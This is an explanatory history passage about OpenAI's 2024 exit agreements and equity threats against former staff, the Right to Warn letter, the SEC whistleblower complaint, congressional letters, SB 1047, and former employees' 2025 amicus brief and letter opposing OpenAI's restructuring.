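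A commenter in the earlier thread pointed to a federal labor board decision against separation agreements of this kind, and to a California law that protects people who disclose unlawful conduct. Neither fits the safety staff's case very well, because the board was concerned with collective bargaining and the California law is about unlawful conduct, while much of what worried the staff was legal.

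The exit agreement could keep former employees quiet even if it was unenforceable. Finding out would have meant risking a lawsuit, and perhaps millions of dollars, against a company with far more money for lawyers.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

OpenAI did not respond to Piper before her first article appeared. Afterward, a spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change in policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

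On Saturday, May 18, Altman apologized on X. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop," and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity and said he was embarrassed by it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and took the blame for not catching it sooner. That would have been around mid-April, when Kokotajlo was leaving without signing, so his refusal may have alerted them, but this is a guess from the dates.

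Piper's second report made the denial harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the separation letter with the sixty-day threat. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether this contradicted what Altman had said.

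Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he read them closely, since chief executives sign many long legal papers that other people have drafted. His denial could be true, but if so, he approved sweeping powers over his employees' pay without finding out what they were. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter he signed contains the threat in a single plain sentence. Whoever knew about it, the clause was not just old wording that everyone had forgotten, because the company's representatives were still using the threat in emails that spring.

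Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening OpenAI told Vox that it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it. It sent notices the next day. In a memo seen by CNBC (2024), the company wrote that, whether or not the person had signed the agreement, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units." It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms.

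### The fight over selling shares

The May 23 promises left OpenAI in control of who could sell their units. Piper had called on OpenAI to commit to letting people sell even if they had refused to sign or had criticized the company. In late May a former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from a sale or force them to give up their units. He had no answer by June 11, when CNBC reported on the dispute.

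Former employees had reason to worry because, in at least two earlier sales, OpenAI had let them sell only up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. Former employees had also usually waited months longer to sell. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees could historically sell at the same price wherever they worked. But in June the company announced that it would stop excluding those who worked for competitors, which seems inconsistent with that statement.

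The announcement was part of a wider retreat, which CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported on June 24. OpenAI gave current and former employees the same sales limit and said it would not force anyone to sell at fair market value. According to Hilton, it had also withdrawn a clause that could take vested equity from people it fired for "cause," including a breach of confidentiality. Current employees would still get priority if people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy.

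That exception mattered in December, when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from about 400 current and former employees. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the eligible shares were worth $2 billion. Current staff could sell up to $10 million each, while OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million each. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, the $400 million of shares left unsold would all have belonged to former employees. They were still much better off than in May, when OpenAI had been telling at least one of them that he might never be able to sell.

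### Who was not clearly released

OpenAI promised to release former employees from their nondisparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Piper wrote that this exception applied to Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees. Piper found that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get a notice but could be released if they wrote to the personnel department.

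The notices also differed. Saunders reported a notice in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement." Schlatter's email released him only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The first version did not reassure Zvi, since a company can change its intentions. Barnes noticed that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email from OpenAI alone was unclear. OpenAI would have had trouble suing anyone after telling the press it had released them, so the danger was probably small, though it would have looked bigger to someone with most of their savings in OpenAI units.

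Schlatter wanted to say publicly that OpenAI had released him, but he was still obliged not to reveal that there had been an agreement. He wrote to OpenAI for permission and got it. Others may have stayed quiet because of the same obligation.

The releases did not affect the ordinary confidentiality agreements that protect company information. Kokotajlo said in June that these made it tricky to give details about what was going wrong at OpenAI. Barnes thought such agreements did more to discourage criticism than the non-disparagement clause did. She also mentioned that a laboratory can make life harder for critics and their friends, and that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. As far as she could remember, fear of financial penalties had never affected her own decisions. The exit agreement was clearly coercive, but Barnes's account suggests that it was not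 the only reason former staff stayed silent.

### How former employees found each other

The LessWrong post included a public list of more than 500 former OpenAI staff who might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released. The post expressed particular concern about people now working in AI policy or safety testing, where a secret promise not to criticize OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest. Hilton thought the post exaggerated this problem, because people in such jobs usually have good reasons to avoid criticizing particular companies anyway.

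The method came from internet companies that feared secret government orders. Such a company publishes a statement that it has never received one, and takes the statement down if it does. Former OpenAI staff who were free to speak could say so on the list, and each added name would strengthen the suspicion that the others were not. But people could stay silent for many other reasons. Three of the people singled out, including Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, turned out never to have signed an exit agreement.

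Piper was confident that OpenAI had released most people, and she had better evidence. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the release all later told her they had received it, and many others confirmed the same. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let OpenAI pick them out, and nobody had told her they had been left out, so she was probably right.

Former employees publicly compared their exit papers in the comments on the post. Saunders posted the wording of the notices, and Schlatter saw that people who had left after 2019 had received a different text from his. Barnes described hers, and Hilton argued with the post's authors about what the clauses meant. Saunders and Hilton signed the Right to Warn letter on June 4, but Barnes and Schlatter are not among its named signers. The post was online by June 1, three days before the letter came out, so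 the signers had probably found each other some other way.

Kokotajlo said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that after the Vox story, Lessig offered to help him for free and other people were getting in touch. Kokotajlo told them, "If you feel similarly to me, here's a good lawyer." This is the best evidence that the dispute created new ties, because it comes from the person who made the introductions. It makes sense that people went to him, since he was the one publicly known to have turned down the money.

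Other signs of contact are weaker. Former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents, but each employee could have gone to Piper separately. People still at OpenAI were angry too. One who resigned in early June wrote on the company's internal chat that "my trust in them has been completely broken," according to CNBC. That employee had the same complaint as Kokotajlo, but there is no sign that the two worked together.

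The exit agreements probably brought in people whom arguments about AGI would not have reached. An employee who thought Kokotajlo was wrong about the dangers of AI could still want to be sure of their own equity. The agreements also gave the critics documents to cite, and that summer the agreements became part of a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In his statement of June 4, Kokotajlo invited his former colleagues to contact him with questions or criticisms, and encouraged those still at OpenAI to keep pushing for transparency.

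## Shared lawyers, the Right to Warn letter and the first appeals to lawmakers, summer 2024

Lawrence Lessig, the law professor Kokotajlo was sending his former colleagues to, founded Creative Commons, which promotes public access to copyrighted work. He had also advised Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents about the platform's harms. Lessig approached Kokotajlo first and offered free help, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

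In the second week of June, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 clients, all former OpenAI employees. A week earlier, when he wrote about the case for CNN, he had ten, or possibly 11, since Zvi counted Kokotajlo and ten others in his summary of the article. The new clients came to him just after June 4, when the Right to Warn letter came out and The New York Times published an interview with Kokotajlo.

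Lessig's clients overlapped with the letter's signers, but the two groups were not the same. Only seven former OpenAI employees signed, so if all 15 clients were former employees, at least eight of them had not, some presumably because they came to him too late. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast summary from June 25, mentions that he represented "some of those employees" who signed, which suggests that other signers had a different lawyer or none.

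### What a shared lawyer could do

Former employees needed advice because they were unsure what they could say. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to their equity, but their ordinary confidentiality agreements still applied. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that everybody he dealt with worried about being held liable for speaking on matters of public importance. People can normally show their own lawyer a contract they have promised to keep secret, and the lawyer must keep the conversation confidential. Lessig would not tell the reporter what advice he was giving.

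Lessig could also negotiate with OpenAI for all of them. In the spring, company representatives had refused individual employees even an extra week to read the exit agreement. They would have found it harder to refuse a well-known professor who represented 15 people and had the attention of the press. Lessig said he hoped OpenAI would free his clients to speak without a fight, and that he was otherwise considering "legislation, or litigation."

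The arrangement lowered the risk to each person, because nobody had to make demands alone or pay a lawyer. But anyone who broke a confidentiality agreement would still have been personally liable.

A shared lawyer can also connect people who cannot safely approach each other. He may know of worried people who don't know about one another, and with their permission he can pass on messages or introduce them. This would have been especially useful to people still at OpenAI. But 15 people can hire the same lawyer without meeting, and there is no public evidence that Lessig connected any of his clients that summer. In the known introductions, Kokotajlo introduced people to Lessig.

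Lessig was still representing former employees in April 2025, when he filed a brief for 12 of them in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

### Who organized and signed the letter

Kokotajlo organized the Right to Warn letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, according to the Associated Press. Ziegler had left long before Altman's dismissal and the resignations of 2024, and had since worked at the safety research groups Redwood Research and METR. He told the news agency that he had not been afraid to speak out inside OpenAI when he worked there, but that commercial pressure now worried him.

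It isn't clear how they recruited the others, and AIWI concedes that little is publicly known about how the coalition formed. The New York Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, described a group that had rallied "in recent days" and said the departures of Sutskever and Leike had spurred other former employees to speak out. Neither man signed the letter. If the exit agreements started the effort, as Kokotajlo's account suggests, the group had less than three weeks to organize between the Vox report and the letter.

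The published text of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has 13 signers.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly at OpenAI | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| Currently at OpenAI | None | 4 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | Ramana Kumar | None |
| Currently at Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda, who had also worked at Anthropic | None |

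The Times counted nine signers from OpenAI instead of 11, perhaps because it used an earlier list. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but were not among its 13 signers.

Wainwright had worked on alignment at OpenAI since 2021 and left in June 2024, according to AIWI. He said his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned" and he doubted the board could make the company put its mission ahead of profit. The letter barely touched on nonprofit control. The signers wrote only that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

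Kokotajlo told the Times that the four current employees had withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Outsiders cannot check who they were, but Kokotajlo and the other named signers risked their own reputations by signing alongside them. The letter is therefore better evidence of dissent inside OpenAI than the anonymous letter to the board in November 2023, which nobody vouched for. Still, it is evidence of dissent among only four employees, at a company that had 770 the previous autumn. Six of the 11 OpenAI signers stayed anonymous even though the company had promised less than two weeks earlier to stop enforcing its ban on criticism, so the promise had evidently not reassured them.

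The group had a website, a press address and a general contact address, but the site named no officers or legal entity. Kokotajlo described the group in similarly informal terms that day, writing that some people who had recently resigned "have come together to ask for a broader commitment to transparency."

### What the signers wanted

They asked every advanced AI company to commit to four principles:

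- The company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- It would give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
- It would let them discuss their concerns in public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Until an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees would remain free to go straight to the public.

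In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained these as principles that companies and legislators would still have to turn into precise rules. He distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions about safety. Employees could report either kind through the anonymous channel if it was relevant to a risk, because the recipients would have a duty to protect it. In public, they could ordinarily reveal internal discussions but not trade secrets.

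Saunders's example of justified disclosure is an employee called Eve, who reports a concern through her company's anonymous channel. The company's policy promises an answer within thirty days. When none comes, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible. He did not defend an employee who ignores a working channel and posts the company's intellectual property on Twitter.

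He also thought a good channel had to reach the directors and people outside the company at the same time. His example of a bad one was a phone line to a single board member, who could tell who was calling and might want to keep an embarrassing problem quiet.

Hilton gave a practical reason for these efforts in a statement that Zvi quoted. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities, was well drafted, but staff might get too little time to apply it before a launch. If the company broke one of its commitments, an employee who noticed could complain only to the company, and outsiders had no good way to find out.

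Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He signed partly to show that the signers were not singling out OpenAI. Saunders later told Business Insider that the principles had come out of two events at OpenAI, the firing of Aschenbrenner and the requirement that staff sign nondisclosure agreements (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action*, 2024).

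### Did employees already have a right to warn?

Lessig argued that whistleblower laws typically protect people who report crimes or other violations. No law yet regulated much of what worried the signers, so an employee who thought a model was dangerous but could not point to a broken law might have no protection.

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer in Washington, was less pessimistic. In about 45 states, including California, employees can have some protection when they raise a matter of public policy with the authorities, even if nobody has broken the law. Kohn believed this would cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024).

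Kohn was talking about reports to the authorities, but the signers also wanted to be able to warn the public. Even if Kohn was right about the law, the signers would still have lacked part of what they asked for. Employees would also have had to risk their careers on a general exception when no court had settled whether it applied to AI.

### OpenAI's response and the objections

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded with a statement about safety and debate, and the company gave Fortune almost the same statement in August. Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee led by directors and the company's own safety leaders.

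Employees could take complaints to the hotline and the committee, but both were inside OpenAI, and the signers wanted an independent outside recipient. In the replies that the press quoted, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles.

Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who would later lead its Mission Alignment team, responded to the proposal itself. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection, but thought the signers were asking for "carte blanche to make disclosures at will." He argued that leaks from AI laboratories could be dangerous. He also said the laboratories had let their staff worry about AI in public for years, on the understanding that they kept company secrets. If safety staff reserved the right to break that understanding, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

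"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, because the signers accepted that employees should reveal no more than necessary and should first use an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization, once an adequate one existed. Achiam still had a good point, because the signers did not define "adequate" and evidently thought that OpenAI had no such channel. If the company had adopted their wording that day, its employees could have gone to the press immediately and decided for themselves what the public needed to know.

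Saunders and Ziegler replied that the principle was meant to get companies to build a channel that worked. A company that loses nothing by ignoring complaints has little reason to build one. Zvi supported the other three principles but thought this one went too far, and he doubted that employees would believe any promise not to retaliate.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the prediction about meetings. She said her colleagues had invited her into launch discussions knowing that she might raise ethical concerns that would delay the product. Her experience is evidence that companies can tolerate internal objections, but it doesn't show whether they would be as relaxed about someone who might later talk to a reporter.

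### The complaint that they gave few details

Platformer wrote that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed, and found only one specific allegation in the Times interview. Kokotajlo had said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get approval from the two companies' joint safety board. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

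Microsoft later changed its account. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) said the company had admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it. Kokotajlo had been right about the part that Microsoft denied most firmly. The admission doesn't settle whether the board should have stopped the later release.

The signers said they gave so few details because confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Platformer accepted that this might be why the charges felt thin, but still found the letter vague about what safe development would involve. According to Gazetteer SF, Kokotajlo seemed uncomfortable when the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* pressed him for examples. He answered that public information was enough to understand the danger of AGI.

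The explanation is reasonable, especially as the signers were campaigning against those same agreements. But it is hard to test, because someone with no damaging secrets would also have to decline to answer. It is also incomplete, since Kokotajlo evidently felt able to describe the Indian test and Nanda had no particular allegation to make. The letter is good evidence that the signers thought employees needed more freedom to speak, but weak evidence of what those employees would have revealed.

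### The complaint to the SEC

At about the same time, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor-protection laws. Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, represented them, and Lessig had no known part in the case. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC received the complaint in June, though it is often dated to July. The lawyers sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, on July 1, and the Post made it public on July 13.

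Their case was narrower than the Right to Warn campaign. SEC rules prohibit companies from getting in the way of people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The lawyers said OpenAI's agreements broke the law in four ways, which the firm listed in its press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

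- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Employees gave up the financial rewards that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

The SEC could act on these allegations based on the wording of the agreements alone, whether or not OpenAI's technology was dangerous or the company had ever sued anyone. It had penalized companies for such wording before. In 2015 it sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the text. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that restricted clients. OpenAI's decision to back down in May therefore did not necessarily protect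 it.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper agreement and make it tell past and current employees about their rights. They also wanted an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements might have kept employees from reporting, as Kohn (2024) explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Post that the company wanted to protect employees' rights and had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to the German technology site heise.

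Kohn said in July that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. According to AIWI, no penalty or other action has become public since.

Newspapers and senators wrote about "whistleblowers," but Kohn was careful to say "one or more," so there may have been only one. Nobody outside the case knows whether any complainant had signed the Right to Warn letter or consulted Lessig. Contact between the two efforts is plausible because they had similar aims and started within weeks of each other, but on the public evidence they were separate.

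### Letters from Congress

The complainants sent a copy of the July 1 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long defended whistleblowers, and the Post got it from his office. Over the next month, members of Congress sent Altman three letters.

On July 22, five senators wrote to OpenAI about the 20 percent of computing power it had promised for safety research and about its treatment of employees. In the letter, sent from Senator Schatz's office, they asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms it could use to punish critics, such as the power to exclude them from share sales. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

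Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on July 31. According to a summary that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote a week later, Kwon said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees and had sent them another notice in July. In some of the May notices, OpenAI had written only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreement. Kwon added that employees were free to report to any government agency and that the hotline had existed since March.

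On August 1 Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. That was a good way to find out whether the consent requirement described in the SEC complaint had affected anyone. He cited both the complaint and the Right to Warn letter, so by then two apparently separate efforts had reached the same senator.

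On August 8, Warren and Trahan wrote to ask how many reports the hotline had received and how many had gone to the board. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook allowed something that an employment contract prohibited. The answer mattered because Kwon's reply had relied partly on the handbook.

In their letter, Warren and Trahan mistakenly wrote that the group behind the open letter had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly." Kokotajlo had written those words in an email to his team when he resigned in April. The 13 signers had not collectively said this, and Nanda had said that he was not making an accusation against his own employers. Kokotajlo was so prominent that people could easily mistake his views for the group's.

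There is no sign that the alumni drafted or requested the letters from Congress, which drew mainly on press reports and the documents sent to Grassley. But because of the publicity, OpenAI went from answering worried former employees one at a time in May to explaining its contracts to the Senate by August.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature was meanwhile considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that applied mainly to developers who spent at least $100 million training a model. They would have to adopt and follow a safety plan, including a way to shut the model down, to reduce the risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. The bill would later require outside audits, and it protected employees who revealed that a company was breaking its plan.

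On August 21, 2024, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and emphasized its support for federal regulation. Kokotajlo and Saunders answered within days with their own letter. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly, and that the company's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith," as Fortune reported.

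The accusation is understandable, because in 2023 Altman had told the Senate that AI regulation was essential and that companies should test their models before releasing them. But a company can sincerely want national rules and still object to a state's. The two men had also left OpenAI before the lobbying campaign began, so their time there gave them no proof of its motives in that campaign. Their letter came from the two of them alone and did not commit the other signers of the Right to Warn letter to supporting the bill.

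Lessig also campaigned for the bill. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) argued that it would only make companies keep promises they said they were already keeping. He wrote that voluntary promises were not enough because whistleblowers had revealed that some companies did not follow their own safety procedures. He thought the bill was imperfect but worth passing. He wrote under his own name and did not mention his OpenAI clients, so the article may not reflect their views.

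Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

### Saunders before the Senate

On September 17, Saunders testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with Senator Richard Blumenthal presiding. The committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the other witnesses as the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, the technology policy adviser David Evan Harris and Helen Toner, whom OpenAI's staff had helped force off its board ten months earlier.

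Saunders spoke for himself but attached the Right to Warn letter to his statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He described his three years at OpenAI and said the company was raising billions of dollars to build AGI. He warned that AGI could do catastrophic harm, as TechTarget reported in *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*.

Saunders was more specific about security than the signers had been in June. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he told the senators, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint before OpenAI fired him. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, so they may have drawn on some of the same experiences.

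Toner and Saunders had both opposed Altman's leadership, in different ways, and both testified at the hearing. The subcommittee chose the witnesses, so this doesn't show that they were working together.

The demand for whistleblower protection outlasted SB 1047. In May 2025 Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill that would protect people who report AI risks and stop companies from enforcing agreements that silence them. The bill was still before Congress when AIWI described it. In California, Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law that protects whistleblowers, in September 2025.

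## The court brief and the letter to the attorneys general, April and May 2025

For most of 2024, the alumni had argued about who could speak and to whom. On December 27, OpenAI announced a plan to change its business into a public benefit corporation, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer govern how OpenAI built its technology. The plan turned the alumni's attention to who controlled the company.

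The plan also affected the right to warn. In June 2024, the Right to Warn letter had asked for an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. Such a channel was more useful while the board had a legal duty to put the mission first and two attorneys general could enforce it. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. An employee could still warn them that a model was dangerous, but they would have more reason to listen to investors.

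In April 2025, several of the same signers defended OpenAI's nonprofit structure, though they had doubted that a company's own governance could keep it honest. These positions are compatible, since a weak safeguard can be better than none. *Not for Private Gain*, the letter to the attorneys general, addressed the problem in a footnote. It acknowledged that readers might take its list of promises OpenAI had allegedly broken as evidence that nonprofit control didn't work. It replied that the structure at least gave the authorities a commitment they could hold OpenAI to, and that "the answer is to enforce it."

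OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank, according to Goldman (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. It also needed the approval of both attorneys general.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk was already suing in federal court to stop the restructuring, claiming that Altman and OpenAI had broken their promise to keep the organization a nonprofit. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it while the case went on, because Musk had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits," but she offered him an early trial (Fortune, 2025). By then OpenAI and Microsoft had also asked her to dismiss his claims. On April 11, twelve former employees asked for permission to file an amicus brief opposing dismissal.

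The 12 were Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton, Wainwright, Adler, Campbell, Krueger, Ngo, Wu, Todor Markov, Girish Sastry and Neil Chowdhury. Most had worked on safety, alignment or policy, and between them they had been at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024.

There seems to be no public account of who proposed the brief or how the others joined. Lawrence Lessig, who filed it, declined to comment for Ghaffary and Nayak's Bloomberg article, *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*. The most likely explanation is that the group grew out of existing ties. Lessig had represented former employees since the previous spring, four of the 12 had signed the Right to Warn letter, and several others had worked together at OpenAI. But it is unclear how many were already his clients, or whether he recruited them or they brought him the idea.

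Lessig had help from Eugene Volokh, a law professor known for his work on free speech. Volokh wrote in a Volokh Conspiracy post, *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), that he had been local counsel on the brief and was "not otherwise involved in the case." Local counsel is a lawyer admitted to a particular court who assists a lawyer from elsewhere, so the role is weak evidence of what Volokh thought of OpenAI.

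The signers' main argument was that OpenAI had promised its own staff nonprofit control. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* summarizes their claim that OpenAI used its structure to recruit people who worried about AI safety, some of whom turned down Google or Anthropic because of that structure. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), they described a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's governance "critical." They argued that giving up control would "fundamentally violate" the nonprofit's mission. They were particularly worried about the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, because shareholders in control of the company would want it to race to catch up instead, perhaps by "cutting corners on safety."

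Musk could not supply this evidence himself. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and he was suing over what the founders had told him as a donor. The former employees could describe what the company kept telling its staff for years after he left. Their account made the nonprofit structure harder to dismiss as a formality that nobody had relied on, though it didn't prove that OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise.

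### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added his own three-page declaration, which connected the new dispute to the 2024 exit agreements. Altman had denied knowing about the threat to equity, and Markov concluded from this denial that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees." Goldman quoted those words on the day of the filing.

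Markov then reasoned that if Altman had lied about the exit agreements, he was probably lying about other important things, including whether OpenAI meant to follow its Charter. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without limiting the company's growth, and he thought the restructuring plan confirmed this.

The declaration is good evidence of how the exit agreements destroyed one employee's trust, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he may have signed the documents without reading them closely. Dishonesty about a contract also does not prove that OpenAI's leaders were insincere about the Charter from the beginning. They could have believed in it in 2018 and abandoned it when they needed more money.

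Markov told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain. "A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity," he said, so a victory for Musk could cost him a lot of money. Greed is therefore an unlikely motive, although he also worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors and presumably wanted it to do well.

OpenAI did not respond directly to what he had said about Altman. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its business would have the same structure as Musk's company xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work." This did not address the signers' objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. Some of their colleagues had also chosen OpenAI over Anthropic because the two were structured differently.

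### Why the signers kept their distance from Musk

The filing supported Musk's side on the question before the judge. It was formally titled as a brief in support of his opposition to the motions to dismiss, and Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) was a typical headline. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg that the brief "confirms what we already knew" and that Altman had used the mission as a prop to exploit both Musk and talented researchers.

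Markov, however, wrote on X that the nonprofit had to keep control and that this had "nothing to do with Elon Musk." Musk owned a rival AI company, and in February a group he led had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which turned it down. Two days before the alumni filed, OpenAI had countersued Musk, accusing him of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow the company down for his own benefit. Markov had good reason to separate the issue from Musk, because anyone who seemed to side with Musk was open to the same accusation.

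The signers' interests also differed from Musk's. They wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control. If Musk won, he might get damages or weaken a competitor, but the signers didn't need either. Some of them would probably have been alarmed if Musk had got control himself, although the public statements from April don't mention this.

### What the court did with the brief

Gonzalez Rogers turned the brief down on May 1. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

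Her reason was the stage the case had reached. When defendants ask for dismissal, the judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim, and leaves the question of what happened for later. She was already assuming that Musk's account of OpenAI's promises to remain a nonprofit was correct, so more evidence of those promises could not affect her decision. The brief's strength was its firsthand detail about meetings and recruitment, which was therefore of no use to her at this stage.

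She had been more receptive to an amicus brief from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported Musk's request to halt the restructuring. Encode filed in December, when she was deciding whether to grant an injunction and had to consider the public interest. The alumni might have had a better chance if they had filed then too.

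In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers let much of Musk's case continue. She dismissed his claim that emails between the founders formed an express contract, but he could still argue that OpenAI's conduct implied one. His claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust also survived. The signers therefore got most of what they had asked for, though the court didn't use anything they wrote. In May 2026, a jury decided that Musk had sued too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

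### The letter to the attorneys general

Before the judge ruled, some of the alumni had also written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings. More than 30 people sent the 25-page letter on April 17. They made it public on April 23 and also sent it to the nonprofit's board.

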